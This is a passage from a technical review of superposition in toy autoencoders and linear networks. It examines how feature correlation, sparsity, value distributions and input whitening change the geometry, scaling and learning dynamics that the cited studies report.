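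### Why interference looks like noise

Let Iᵢ be the interference on feature i, the sum of (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)xⱼ over all other features j, and let Σᵢⱼ be the covariance of features i and j. Suppose each feature has its mean subtracted. The covariance between Iᵢ and feature i is then the sum of (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)Σᵢⱼ over the other features. If the features are independent, every term is zero. The interference then gives no information about feature i and can only add error, so error is lowest when overlaps are small or negative and the ReLU and a negative bias remove as much of the interference as they can.

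If the features are correlated, the sum can be positive. An overlap with the same sign as the covariance pushes the readout towards the correct value. Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference.

The effect is clearest when the covariance matrix has rank m or less, which means that the data vary along at most m directions. As noted earlier, a linear autoencoder can then reproduce every input exactly. It does this by projecting the input onto those directions, so

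xᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖²xᵢ + Iᵢ, and therefore Iᵢ = (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)xᵢ.

The interference is now proportional to the signal. For example, twelve features spaced evenly around a circle, with xₖ = cos(θ − 30°k) for a random angle θ, vary along only two directions. The projection onto those directions has Wᵢ·Wⱼ = cos(30°(i − j))/6. Each feature supplies one sixth of its own readout, and the other eleven supply the remaining five sixths. If feature i had the value 1 and all the others were zero, which never happens in these data, its readout would be only 1/6.

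This solution also needs much smaller weights. The projection's squared weights sum to m, the number of dimensions, while those of a network that filters out interference sum to about n, the number of features. In the example the sums are 2 and 12, and for 10,000 features in 200 dimensions they would be 200 and 10,000. Weight decay penalises this sum, so Prieto and colleagues expected weight decay and a narrow middle layer to push even ReLU networks towards constructive interference.

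Real data are at best approximately low-rank. Variation outside the main m directions causes errors, such as small positive outputs for absent features. A ReLU with a negative bias can remove some of these errors, so a network can use both the low-rank structure and the ReLU's filtering at once.

### Correlated pairs in the original autoencoder

Elhage and colleagues had already tried a simple form of correlation, in which the two features in a pair were active on the same inputs but had independent values. With two such pairs in two dimensions, the network put the features in each pair at right angles. When the features in each pair were instead never active together, the network put them in opposite directions, where the ReLU removes all the interference between them.

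Two dimensions did not have room for each of the three correlated pairs to be orthogonal. When the features were active less than about 5% of the time, they formed a hexagon with partners side by side, an arrangement that Elhage and colleagues say independent features do not produce. As the features became active more often, pairs began to collapse, with both partners pointing the same way. One pair collapsed at activity rates of roughly 5% to 15%, two at 15% to 20%, and all three above 25%.

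A collapsed pair stores only the sum of its two features. Suppose the pair has its own dimension and is active a quarter of the time. The correlation between the two features is then about 0.69. The best linear decoder estimates each feature as half the sum plus an offset, and its R² is (1 + 0.69)/2, or about 0.85, compared with 0.5 for independent features. This is below the threshold of 0.9 suggested earlier for a recovered feature, but a threshold of 0.8 would count both features as recovered even though the network stores nothing that distinguishes them. Testing a decoder on the difference between the two features would reveal the collapse, because its R² would be zero.

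### Twelve features with cyclic correlations

In those pairs, the difference between partners accounts for so much of the variance that discarding it would noticeably increase the network's loss. Prieto and colleagues wanted data closer to low rank, so they generated twelve features modelled on the months of the year. Each sample has a position on a circle, and features near that position are likely to be active, with the value 1. They trained a linear autoencoder and a ReLU autoencoder, both with tied weights, for a range of widths m.

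The linear network always projected the data onto its top m principal components. The ReLU network did nearly the same when m was below 6, and its weights showed the circle in the data. From m = 6 to m = 10, its weights no longer showed the circle, and it stored the features in opposite pairs. At m = 12 it had room for every feature, and WᵀW approached the identity matrix. Data arranged on a sphere or a figure of eight gave a similar progression. The two networks were alike at two and three dimensions and differed at larger widths.

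The change at m = 6 makes sense, since six opposite pairs need exactly six dimensions. The data also make it unusually easy for two opposite features to share a dimension. With the default settings in Prieto and colleagues' appendix, each feature is active about 36% of the time, so two independent features would be active together in about 13% of samples, but features on opposite sides of the circle are active together in only about 0.5%. A ReLU decoder therefore almost never has to recover both members of an opposite pair at once. Correlation favours the circle in narrow networks and the opposite pairs in wider ones.

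### Ten thousand words from Wikipedia

For a more realistic test, Prieto and colleagues used the Wikipedia data described earlier, in which each feature indicates whether one of 10,000 common words occurs in a passage. They left out very common words such as prepositions and trained on about 1.6 million passages, each 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs long.

In a ReLU network with 200 dimensions, words with related meanings formed clusters, such as sports, proper names and verbs. The clusters were weaker at 800 dimensions but returned when the researchers added weight decay, as the comparison of weight sizes predicts. The clusters did not depend on the method used to plot them in two dimensions. They also appeared with a second collection of web text, and in a two-layer transformer trained to list the words it had seen so far.

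Words with an R² below 0.3 also formed clusters, so a cluster does not show that the network can recover the words in it. The network had placed these words near related ones without storing enough information to determine which word was present.

The names of the months formed a circle in the learned weights, as they did in the principal components of the data. No two months were orthogonal, yet a linear decoder recovered them with an R² of 0.98. This fits what Prieto and colleagues call linear superposition, in which features overlap but a linear decoder can still recover them. It is weaker evidence that the months help to reconstruct one another, because the network had 1,000 dimensions, and twelve overlapping directions in so large a space can still be easy for a linear decoder to separate.

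The network reconstructs some words better in context than alone, which is evidence of constructive interference. If interference were only noise, the network would reconstruct each word best alone. The R² for "Beatles" was close to zero when it was the only active feature, but above 0.5 on real passages. In 81% of the held-out passages containing "Beatles", the other words brought its output closer to the correct value. The share was also 81% for "Christmas", whose output was only 0.2 alone, with words such as "December" supplying the rest. For "mbar", a unit of air pressure, context helped in every passage.

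The same context can appear without the word, as when a passage names all four members of the band but never uses the word "Beatles". The ReLU and a negative bias then keep the output near zero. The drawback is that the network reconstructs the word poorly when it occurs in an unusual context, because it stores the word only partly and relies on the context for the rest.

Constructive interference helps with words such as "Beatles", but this network still needs the ReLU to recover more features than it has dimensions. With 800 dimensions and a threshold of 0.5, a linear decoder could recover the 522 most frequent words, which is fewer than the number of dimensions. Another 4,073 words were recoverable only with a nonlinear decoder, bringing the total to 4,595, or 5.7 words per dimension.

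### What depended on independence

The table applies these findings to the claims about the autoencoder.

| Claim | With correlated features |
|---|---|
| The network recovers more features than it has dimensions | Holds, with 4,595 words in 800 dimensions at R² of at least 0.5 |
| Interference is noise that the network has to filter out | Fails; for many words it improves the reconstruction |
| Features generally form regular polygons and similar shapes | Fails; clusters and ordered circles appear, and opposite pairs remain in some cases |

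The second and third claims therefore depend on the features being independent, but the first does not. The first result uses a lower threshold than the 0.9 suggested earlier, and Prieto and colleagues do not report a count at 0.9.

The failure of the polygons is harder to attribute to correlation alone, because real words also differ greatly in frequency, which by itself changes how a network arranges its features. A direct control would shuffle each word's column of zeros and ones separately across the passages, which would keep every word's frequency but destroy the correlations. If clusters and circles disappeared after retraining on the shuffled data, correlation would be the cause. All of these autoencoders also had tied weights, and Prieto and colleagues list the untied case as future work.

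Shi and colleagues similarly conclude in their survey that the outcome depends on the full distribution of the features and on the training objective, not just on correlation. *Spectral Superposition* distinguishes features that share dimensions because there are too few dimensions from features that share them because they are related. A researcher who finds an overlap could compare it with the covariance of the two features to see which explanation fits.

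### Two ways to get a circle

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) explain the circle of months mathematically in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*. They observed that how often two months occur together in text depends only on the interval between them. When a covariance matrix has this property, its principal components are sine and cosine waves around the year. Neighbouring months occur together most, so the waves with one cycle per year usually carry more variance than faster ones. Plotting each month by its values on the one-cycle sine and cosine waves gives a circle.

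Karkada and colleagues also tested whether the circle depends on months appearing together in sentences. They removed every sentence that contained two months, and the circle persisted in word embeddings of moderate dimension. They attribute this to a hidden variable that controls the statistics. Here it could be the time of year, which links each month to words such as "snow" or "harvest", and through them to neighbouring months. Removing one visible source of correlation is therefore not enough to make features independent.

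The same reasoning applies to other symmetries. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) proved in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* that whenever a group of symmetries leaves co-occurrence unchanged, the embeddings consist of that group's equivalents of sines and cosines. They used this to explain why language models represent objects in the night sky on a sphere.

A circle can also form without correlations. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied represents numbers by sines and cosines because it uses them to compute modular addition, not because some numbers occur together more often. Prieto and colleagues trained a similar network on addition modulo 113, with each pair of numbers appearing only once. Its accuracy was 94% when they kept only the directions that encode the important sines and cosines, and 3% when they removed only those directions. They got a comparable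 result with a network that learned the relative positions of 1,000 US cities and had a map in its internal vectors. To establish that correlation caused a circle, a researcher therefore has to find the cyclic pattern in the data as well as in the weights.

### Geometry that repeats across seeds

Correlation also affects how much the learned arrangement varies from run to run. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) studies this in a classifier instead of an autoencoder. Each class has its own inputs, and the correct answer is the class whose inputs have the largest sum. The network compresses the inputs through a narrow layer with no activation function and then scores each class.

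The researchers compared three kinds of data. In the first, all inputs were independent. In the second, the inputs of each class were active together with those of one partner class. In the third, the classes formed a cycle, and neighbours in the cycle were often active together. For each kind, the researchers trained ten networks from different seeds and recorded the cosine of the angle between each pair of class directions. They then correlated these lists of cosines for all 45 pairs of networks. A correlation of 1 means that two networks arranged the classes identically, apart from rotation or reflection.

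| Classes and dimensions | Independent | Paired | Cyclic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 in 2 | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.92 |
| 30 in 10 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.88 |
| 90 in 30 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.80 |

Cyclic correlations made the arrangement almost the same every time. Pairing had a clear effect in the smallest network but little in the larger ones, which makes sense because pairing constrains each class relative to only one other. The paper's significance tests probably overstate the certainty, because the 45 comparisons reuse the same ten networks and so are not independent. The gap between 0.18 and 0.92 is too large for this to matter much.

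Similarity can be low even when the shape is unchanged. If every network formed the same pentagon but placed the classes around it in a random order, the average similarity would be zero. Independent features with equal frequency and importance are interchangeable, so nothing in the data favours one order over another, but correlations make some orders better than others. A study of geometry should therefore report the shape and the order of the classes separately, because an assumption may affect only one of them.

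The order affects how often an adversarial attack on one network works on another. Stevinson and colleagues searched for small changes to an input that made one network choose the wrong class, then tried the same changes on networks trained from other seeds. The changes worked on these other networks 5% of the time with independent inputs, 33% with paired inputs and 98% with cyclic ones.

The pattern extended to some image classifiers. Networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, arranged the classes almost identically across seeds (correlation 0.99) when the narrow layer had two dimensions. When the researchers started from a network already trained on millions of other images, accuracy was close to 100% and the order of the classes became random. Each photograph belongs to one class in both cases, so correlations between the labels cannot explain the difference.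 Stevinson and colleagues suggest that the order reflects which classes the network confuses, and that the better network no longer confused any of them.

### Independence or range

In the cases so far, dropping independence changed the result, but in research on modular representations, independence was a stronger assumption than the result needed. A representation is modular if each neuron responds to only one of the variables the network encodes. In 2023, James Whittington and colleagues proved that certain energy-saving networks become modular when the variables are statistically independent. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, found that modularity depends mostly on whether the variables can reach their extreme values in every combination.

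Their basic network is a linear autoencoder with more neurons than variables, so it has no shortage of room. Neurons cannot have negative activity, the network must reconstruct the variables perfectly, and training minimises the average squared activity plus a penalty on the weights. Each neuron needs a bias just large enough to keep its activity from going below zero. For two variables with mean zero, a neuron that responds to w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ needs a bias b equal to the size of the most negative value this sum takes. Two separate neurons need biases b₁ and b₂. If c is the covariance of the variables, mixing saves energy when

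b² + 2w₁w₂c < b₁² + b₂².

If both terms of the sum can reach their minimum together, the mixed neuron needs the full b = b₁ + b₂. If they never do, b can be smaller.

Two small datasets show the difference. In the first, s₁ and s₂ are each 1 or −1. They are equal 80% of the time and opposite 20% of the time, with the two possible pairs equally common in each case. Their correlation is 0.6, but all four corners of the square occur. In the second, the pair (s₁, s₂) takes the values (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) equally often, so no corner occurs even though the correlation is zero.

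The modular code has one neuron for s₁ and one for s₂. The mixed code has one neuron for (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and one for (s₁ − s₂)/√2. Both allow perfect reconstruction and have the same weight penalty, so only the activity differs.

| Data | Correlation | Average squared activity, modular | Average squared activity, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four corners occur | 0.6 | 4 | 6 |
| No corner occurs | 0 | 3 | 2 |

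In the first dataset, each modular neuron has an activity of 0 or 2 equally often, so its average square is 2. The mixed neurons each need a bias of √2, and their average squares are 3.6 and 2.4. In the second dataset, the mixed neurons need a bias of only 1/√2, because s₁ and s₂ are never both at an extreme. The correlated variables therefore get separate neurons, while mixing the uncorrelated ones gives a lower average square than separating them.

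Raising the 80% to 99% would not change the first result. Dorrell and colleagues prove that the best representation is modular whenever all the extreme corners occur, however strong the correlation. They also give an exact condition for modularity in other datasets, and show a dataset in which removing a single data point turns a modular representation into a mixed one.

The trend also held in networks with ReLUs. One network took an image with a single lit pixel as input and output which of nine regions the pixel was in and which of nine positions it had within that region. Neurons mixed region and position much more when corner combinations of the two were removed than when correlations were added that kept every combination possible, even when both changes made the variables equally informative about each other. Without the energy penalties and the ban on negative activity, the network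 did not become modular even with independent variables.

A researcher who adds correlations without forbidding any combinations of values could therefore conclude that independence hardly matters, while one who forbids some could conclude that it is essential. Elhage and colleagues used both methods for pairs of features. Their correlated pairs can take any two values between 0 and 1 when active, but their mutually exclusive pairs can never both be large. Correlation and range should have separate rows in the inventory of assumptions.

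The result about range itself depends on perfect reconstruction. Dorrell and colleagues gave one corner of a square a probability of 0.01 and split the rest equally among the other three. The network was modular when the penalty on reconstruction errors was strong, but with a weaker penalty it made errors on the rare corner and mixed the variables. This matters for sparse features because their extreme combinations are even rarer. Two independent features that are each active 5% of the time are active together on only 0.25% of inputs, so a network that is allowed some error may represent them as if they never occurred together.

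## Changing how often and how strongly features are active

Papers usually describe the individual distribution of each feature in the superposition autoencoder as sparse. That word covers four assumptions: each feature is active with a low probability p, every feature has the same p, active values are uniformly distributed, and no value is negative. An experiment that varies "sparsity" normally changes only p and keeps the other three assumptions.

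### Phase diagrams for two features

Elhage and colleagues drew their simplest phase diagram for two features in one dimension. They fixed the importance of one feature at 1, varied the importance I of the other from 0.1 to 10, and varied p from 1 down to 0.01. At each point they trained ten networks, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. The networks either dropped the second feature, stored it in the opposite direction to the first, or gave it the whole dimension, and the changes between these outcomes looked abrupt.

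They compared this map with the calculated losses of three candidates, W = [1, 0], [0, 1] and [1, −1]. With biases at zero, dropping the second feature costs Ip/3. The opposed weights cost (1 + I)p²/6, because when both features are active, the error on each is the smaller of the two values. For I below 1, sharing therefore has the lower loss when

p < 2I/(1 + I).

At I = 0.1, for example, this requires p below 0.18.

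A diagram like this can only include solutions that someone has already proposed. McGrath instead calculated the exact loss for every pair of weights, again without biases. Inactive features add a spike of probability at zero, and the ReLU restricts the integral to inputs with a positive readout, so the loss has a closed form. This is how McGrath found the solution described earlier, in which both features point the same way.

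The exact calculation also explains a blurred area in the diagram of trained networks, near the point where the three regions meet. The best weights there change smoothly with p, but they seem to jump between the opposed and aligned solutions. Some settings have two separate minima, and near a boundary, training can reach the better one from far fewer starting points than the worse one. Averaging nine networks at such a point may mix the two solutions and produce a result that no single network learned.

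The aligned solution depends on the sign of the features. Two independent features that are never negative have a positive average product (p²/4 for uniform values), so a network without biases can reduce its loss by storing their sum. If values were negative as often as positive, the average product would be zero and alignment would not reduce the loss of a linear readout. A network with biases can drop a feature, output its average value of p/2, and get the same loss as the aligned solution. McGrath's extra regime may therefore look different in the original network, which has trainable biases.

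### The fourth moment

Scherlis and colleagues found that features share dimensions in their quadratic network only if the kurtosis k is above 3. The smallest case shows where the 3 comes from. Take two equally important features with mean zero and variance 1, and one neuron that squares its input. If both features have the same squared weight s, the average loss is

2(k − 1)(s − 1)² + 4s².

The first term is the error in the coefficients of x₁² and x₂². The second comes from the unwanted product x₁x₂ that appears when the neuron squares a sum. The best choice is s = (k − 1)/(k + 1), which gives a loss of 4(k − 1)/(k + 1). Dropping one feature gives a loss of k − 1, so sharing is better exactly when k exceeds 3.

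For a feature that is nonzero with probability p, k is the kurtosis of its active values divided by p. If active values are 1 or −1 equally often, then E[x⁴] = E[x²] = p, so k = 1/p and sharing requires p below 1/3. If they are uniform between −1 and 1, then E[x⁴] = p/5 and E[x²] = p/3, so k = 9/(5p) and sharing requires p below 0.6. At p = 0.5 the two datasets are equally sparse, but the best network drops a feature when active values are ±1 and shares the neuron when they are uniform.

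The distribution also affects which features can be in the shared group. In the solution of Scherlis and colleagues, the most important feature in that group can be at most (k − 1)/2 times as important as the least important one. At p = 0.05, this limit is 9.5 for values of ±1 and 17.5 for uniform values.

The earlier comparison of aligned and opposed weights in the ReLU autoencoder extends to any distribution of non-negative active values. With equal importance and no biases, the aligned solution has a loss of pE[v²] − p²E[v]², where v is an active value. The opposed weights [1, −1] have a loss of 2p² times the average square of the smaller of two active values. The table gives the range of p in which sharing has the lower loss. For the quadratic network, each value also gets a random sign.

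| Size of active values | ReLU autoencoder | Quadratic network |
|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | p below 1/3 | p below 1/3 |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | p below 4/7 | p below 3/5 |
| Half of a bell curve | p below 0.73 | p below 1 |
| Exponential | p below 1 | any p, even 1 |

The two networks differ in task, activation function and sign, yet the order of the rows is the same. When the distribution has a longer tail, two active values are more often very unequal. The error in the ReLU network then tends to be the smaller value, while dropping a feature sometimes loses a very large value. Letting the opposed weights grow beyond length one raises the uniform entry only from 0.57 to about 0.58.

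In the quadratic network, sparsity is not necessary when the sizes of active features follow an exponential distribution. A boundary in p is therefore an incomplete result unless the paper also reports the distribution of active values.

The shape of the best arrangement can change as well. Elhage and colleagues also drew a phase diagram for three features in two dimensions, but left out the triangle, in which all three features share both dimensions. Elsewhere they expected the triangle to be the best arrangement for equal, sparse features. For small p, with unit vectors and no biases, the triangle has a loss of 3p²/8 when active values are uniformly distributed. One opposed pair plus a feature with its own dimension has a slightly lower loss, p²/3. If active values are always 1, the losses become 3p²/2 for the triangle and 2p² for the other arrangement, so the triangle is better. This comparison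 doesn't show which arrangement training will find, but setting active values to a constant is an easy and useful test for any claim about geometry.

### Unequal frequencies

Real features differ enormously in frequency. Making a feature rarer has a different effect from making it less important, as the two-feature case shows. If the features have probabilities p₁ and p₂ and equal importance, dropping the second gives a loss of p₂/3, and storing both in opposite directions gives a loss of p₁p₂/3. Both losses are proportional to p₂, so their ratio depends only on p₁. Lowering the second feature's importance, however, makes dropping it more attractive.

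With more features, the network can still drop a rare one. Elhage and colleagues took the pentagon of five features at p = 0.05 and varied how often one of them was active. The other directions moved away from that feature when it became more frequent and closer when it became rarer. The pentagon therefore survived some inequality in frequency, though it became irregular. Below some frequency, it collapsed into two opposed pairs, and the network dropped the rare feature.

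*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* examines how unequal feature frequencies affect a different target result, the rate at which the loss falls as the width m grows. Active features took values drawn uniformly between 0 and 2, and the frequency of the i-th most common feature was often proportional to i^(−α), so a larger α made frequency fall more steeply with rank. The researchers used weight decay to control superposition separately from the data. With positive weight decay, superposition was weak and the model stored roughly the m most frequent features. Negative weight decay pushed every feature vector towards length one, which gave strong superposition, and the model stored nearly all the features.

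| Superposition | Feature frequencies | Loss as width m grows |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Power law with α above 1 | Close to m^(−(α − 1)) |
| Weak | Exponential or linear decline | Not a power law |
| Strong | Exponential or linear decline, or power law with α up to about 1.5 | Close to 1/m |
| Strong | Steeper power law | Close to m^(−2(α − 1)) |

Under weak superposition, the loss is the total frequency of the dropped features times 4/3, the average square of an active value. How fast the loss falls with width therefore depends on how fast the frequencies decline from common features to rare ones. At α = 1.2, doubling the width lowers the loss by only 13%. Under strong superposition, the loss comes mostly from overlaps between feature vectors. When many unit vectors share m dimensions, their average squared overlap is at least about 1/m, whatever the frequencies, so doubling the width halves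 the loss.

The steep case also depends on how many vectors can keep their overlaps that small. The limit is about m²/2, and rarer features have larger overlaps. The total frequency of the features beyond rank m²/2 is proportional to m^(−2(α − 1)). The researchers fitted the exponent with the rule max{1, 2(α − 1)}, which they call an observation. This rule is odd for two sources of error, because the sum of two shrinking terms normally follows the slower one. They suggest that training shifts the error towards whichever source shrinks faster. Their systematic runs used 1,000 features and widths from 10 to 100. Since m²/2 passes 1,000 at a width of 45, the argument about rarer features can apply only at widths below 45.

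At α = 1, changing the average number of active features rescaled the loss but did not change the exponent. The 1/m result therefore holds under changes in overall sparsity and moderate changes in the frequencies. It depends on strong superposition, which the researchers imposed through training.

The researchers checked the prediction against four families of open language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token (a word or piece of a word) as a feature and measured the overlaps in the matrix that scores the next token. The average squared overlap fell roughly as 1/m. After they allowed for a part of the loss that doesn't depend on size, the fitted exponent for the loss was 0.91 ± 0.04. Token frequencies follow a power law with α close to 1, for which weak superposition would predict an exponent near zero, so the check distinguishes the two regimes.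 It is less able to distinguish superposition from other causes, because larger models are also deeper, and the researchers had to assume that the loss due to limited depth falls at a similar rate.

### Partial and full representation

Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, trained the same kind of autoencoder without weight decay. In their main experiment, 10,000 features had equal importance and frequency, and 50 were active on average. Although the features were interchangeable, narrow networks gave some of them vectors of substantial length and the rest vectors of almost zero length. As the networks got wider, more features had vectors of substantial length, until all of them did.

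They counted stored features with r = (Σsᵢ²)²/Σsᵢ⁴, where sᵢ is the length of feature i's vector. r equals the number of stored features if their vectors all have the same length and the other features' vectors are zero. r was above m at every width, so superposition occurred on both sides of the transition from partial to full representation.

The transition depends on whether dropping a feature or storing it adds more to the loss. Dropping it adds a fixed amount, while storing it causes interference that grows with the average number of active features, Ē, and shrinks with m. For n features, the critical width grows in proportion to Ē log(n/Ē). Above this width, the loss falls as 1/m, so this rate doesn't require the artificial push towards unit length, at least when all features are equally frequent.

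The effect of sparsity on the loss depends on network width. Doubling Ē roughly doubles the loss in narrow networks and nearly quadruples it in wide ones. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* reports a roughly proportional increase even under strong superposition. But its networks had unequal feature frequencies and only a few active features per input, so a direct comparison can't show which of these differences explains the discrepancy.

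Guo and colleagues also varied the spread of active values while keeping their mean at 1. A wider spread lowered the critical width, in agreement with the two-feature table, where constant values make sharing hardest. Their simplified formula for very large networks predicts the opposite. With σ for the standard deviation of active values, it gives a critical width of

4σ²/(1 + σ²) × Ē log(n/Ē),

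which falls to zero when active values are constant. The fuller numerical approximation gets the direction right. This formula was derived for the same network as the experiments, so a failure here points to the approximation and not to the mechanism.

When frequencies followed a power law, the critical width rose and the loss fell, because frequent features took more of the available space. The transition stayed clear only for exponents up to about 1. At an exponent of 2, vector lengths varied continuously with frequency, so the features no longer formed two groups. Token frequencies have an exponent near 1, which is close to the limit for separating features into these groups.

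### What the theory requires of the data

Guo and colleagues' results are approximations, which they checked by training networks. They treat interference as following a bell curve, and their main formulas assume that features are independent and that many are active at once, though still a small fraction of the total. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* instead proves bounds on the gain, which is how far the loss can fall below that of a network that always outputs zero. The bounds are for a network whose output function is an odd power, t^q.

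Without superposition, the largest gain is proportional to pm. With superposition, it is at most proportional to pm^q, and it reaches that order when p is no larger than about m^(−q). For a cubic output (q = 3) and ten dimensions (m = 10), this condition holds when features are active in at most about one in a thousand inputs. Superposition can then improve the gain by a factor on the order of m² = 100, although the theorem doesn't specify the constants. For denser features, the upper and lower bounds no longer match, and simulations with 10 and 15 dimensions didn't show which is closer to the true value.

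The theorem requires equal importance, no biases, more than m^q features, and independent features with the same p and distribution of active values. That distribution must be symmetric about zero and have finite moments, meaning that every power of an active value has a finite average. Values of ±1 and values uniform from −1 to 1 qualify, but the original uniform values from 0 to 1 don't.

Another bound limits the gain to a multiple of m at any sparsity. It holds for any pattern of activity, including correlated activity, but requires a stricter condition on feature values. The logarithm of their density must curve downwards everywhere, by an amount between two positive limits. A normal distribution meets this condition, but a uniform distribution doesn't, because its log density is flat, and neither does a two-sided exponential, because its log density is straight on each side of zero.

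Shi and colleagues warn that when two bounds on superposition seem to conflict, they often assume different value distributions, decoders or permitted errors. Elhage and colleagues considered exponential and power-law values natural alternatives, but these values are never negative, so this theorem doesn't cover them. Giving the exponential values random signs would bring them under the first bound. A power law with infinite moments would still fall outside both bounds, and only training runs could show what happens there.

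## Removing input whitening

Results on the superposition autoencoder can depend on the whole distribution of its features. But when a deep linear network trains on squared error from given initial weights, only two summaries of the data affect what it learns, as Golikov (2024) notes in *A Generalization Bound for Nearly-Linear Networks*. For inputs with mean zero, these are the input covariance matrix Σ and the input-output correlation matrix C, which is the average of yxᵀ over the examples. Whitening sets Σ to the identity matrix, so only differences in C can then affect what the network learns.

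### Two modes with whitened inputs

When the learning rate is small, the weights of a two-layer linear network y = W₂W₁x change according to

τ dW₁/dt = W₂ᵀ(C − W₂W₁Σ)
τ dW₂/dt = (C − W₂W₁Σ)W₁ᵀ,

where τ is a time constant inversely proportional to the learning rate. The term in brackets is the part of the correlation that the network has not yet reproduced. Σ appears there because the network's outputs have a correlation of W₂W₁Σ with its inputs.

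With whitened inputs, the bracket becomes C − W₂W₁. Saxe and colleagues then used the singular value decomposition of C, which splits the matrix into modes. Each mode connects one input direction to one output direction with a strength s, and the directions of different modes are orthogonal. They chose starting weights that give each mode its own direction in the hidden layer. If w₁ and w₂ are a mode's weights into and out of that layer, the equations reduce to

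τ dw₁/dt = w₂(s − w₁w₂)
τ dw₂/dt = w₁(s − w₁w₂).

No other mode appears in them. They also keep w₁² − w₂² constant throughout training. A start is balanced if this difference is zero, and small random weights are nearly balanced because both squares are tiny. With w₁ = w₂, the product a = w₁w₂ follows

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a),

and its solution from a starting value a₀ is

a(t) = s / [1 + (s/a₀ − 1)e^(−2st/τ)].

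The factor a makes growth slow at first, and the factor s − a brings it to a stop as a approaches s. The mode reaches half its final strength at t = (τ/2s) ln(s/a₀ − 1).

If two modes with s = 3 and s = 1 both start at a₀ = 0.001, the stronger is half learned at 1.33τ and the weaker at 3.45τ. The stronger mode goes from 10% to 90% of its final value between 0.97τ and 1.70τ, and the weaker between 2.35τ and 4.55τ, so these periods do not overlap. The loss, which is half the sum of the squared gaps, falls from 5 to about 0.45 by 2τ, when the weaker mode has barely begun to grow.

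A single-layer network has no such stages. Its modes follow τ da/dt = s − a, so both are half learned after 0.69τ. The stages therefore come from multiplying two small weights.

Saxe and colleagues trained a network with 32 orthogonal inputs and 1,000 outputs from small random weights instead of the specially chosen ones, and its modes still closely followed the formula. A tanh network behaved similarly on the same task, though they warned that this agreement probably depends on the task.

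### Unequal variances along the same axes

Now let Σ be any covariance matrix whose principal axes coincide with the input directions of the modes. If the inputs have variance λ along a mode's direction, the network's contribution to the bracket is λa instead of a. The mode equation becomes

τ da/dt = 2a(s − λa),

and the mode ends at s/λ. The modes still evolve separately, and the solution has the same form as before with s/λ in place of s at the top and in the ratio to a₀. Gidel, Bach and Lacoste-Julien (2019) published this solution in *Implicit Regularization of Discrete Gradient Dynamics in Linear Neural Networks*, and *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) derives it step by step.

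*Make Haste Slowly* concludes that the input covariance affects a mode's final value but not the time course of learning. This is only approximately true, because the time at which the mode is half learned, (τ/2s) ln(s/(λa₀) − 1), depends on λ. For s = 1, raising λ from 1 to 10 moves this time from 3.45τ to 2.30τ. The effect matters relatively little when the starting weights are very small. Gidel and colleagues proved that as those weights approach zero, with time rescaled to compensate, each mode's curve becomes a sudden jump at a time proportional to 1/s, whatever λ is.

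However, s usually depends on λ. If the correct coefficient for an input direction is β, then s = λβ. Suppose that two directions have coefficients 3 and 1. With whitened inputs, these are also the mode strengths, so the network learns the larger coefficient first. If the first direction has a variance of only 0.2, its strength falls to 0.6, and the network takes 6.67τ to half learn its coefficient, compared with 3.45τ for the second direction. The network still learns the strongest correlation first, but that correlation may not belong to the direction with the largest coefficient.

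Linear autoencoders are a special case because their targets are their inputs, so C = Σ, the axes always coincide, and every mode has s = λ and ends at 1. The network can learn in stages only if the input variances are unequal. Whitening would give every mode the same strength, and the network would learn them all at once. Gidel and colleagues trained autoencoders on 20 inputs generated from five hidden factors of unequal variance. The two-layer network learned in steps close to the prediction, and the single-layer network did not.

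They also relaxed the idealisation that the weights change continuously. With ordinary gradient steps and shared axes, the modes still emerge in order of strength if the step size is small enough. For s = 3 and s = 1, their conditions require a step size below 1/6.

### When the axes differ

If the principal axes of Σ do not match the modes of C, the term W₂W₁Σ mixes the modes. Learning one mode then changes the bracketed term for the others, and there is no general closed-form solution.

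Whitening therefore combines two assumptions, that the inputs have equal variance in every direction and that their axes match the task's. The first implies the second, because inputs with equal variance in every direction match any task's axes. A researcher can drop equal variance and keep the axes aligned, but misaligning the axes requires dropping both assumptions. This leaves three kinds of input to test: whitened, unequal variance with aligned axes, and unequal variance with misaligned axes.

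Watanabe, Karakida and Teramae (2026) studied the misaligned kind in *The Impact of Anisotropic Covariance Structure on the Training Dynamics*. In their main example, they trained a network with 30 inputs, 50 hidden neurons and one output on 10,000 examples. The inputs had variance 21 along one direction, μ, and 1 along all the others. The correct coefficients formed a unit vector β, with a component of 0.3 along μ and 0.954 along a perpendicular direction. With a single output, C has only one mode, so whitened inputs would give a single rise.

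While the weights are tiny, the term containing Σ is negligible, and the network grows in the direction of C. This is the direction of Σβ, which is 9 degrees from μ, although the right answer, β, is 73 degrees from μ. The network therefore starts by learning a direction quite different from β. The middle row of the table gives the best the network could do if it grew only in this direction.

| | Coefficient along μ | Coefficient along the perpendicular direction | Average squared error |
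|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 2.8 |
| Best fit along the first direction | 0.307 | 0.046 | 0.82 |
| End | 0.300 | 0.954 | 0 |

In the first phase, the network learns the coefficient of the high-variance direction almost correctly, and in the second it learns the other coefficient. In the simulation, the loss stayed on a plateau, dropped sharply and then declined smoothly. There was no second plateau, which makes sense because the readout weights were already large by then.

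Watanabe and colleagues showed that two coupled equations describe the whole process when the starting weights are small. The first phase approximately follows the whitened solution's S-shaped curve, with the length of Σβ as its strength. The coupling that starts the second phase is

ν = ρ(1 + ρ)A√(1 − A²) / [1 + ρ(2 + ρ)A²],

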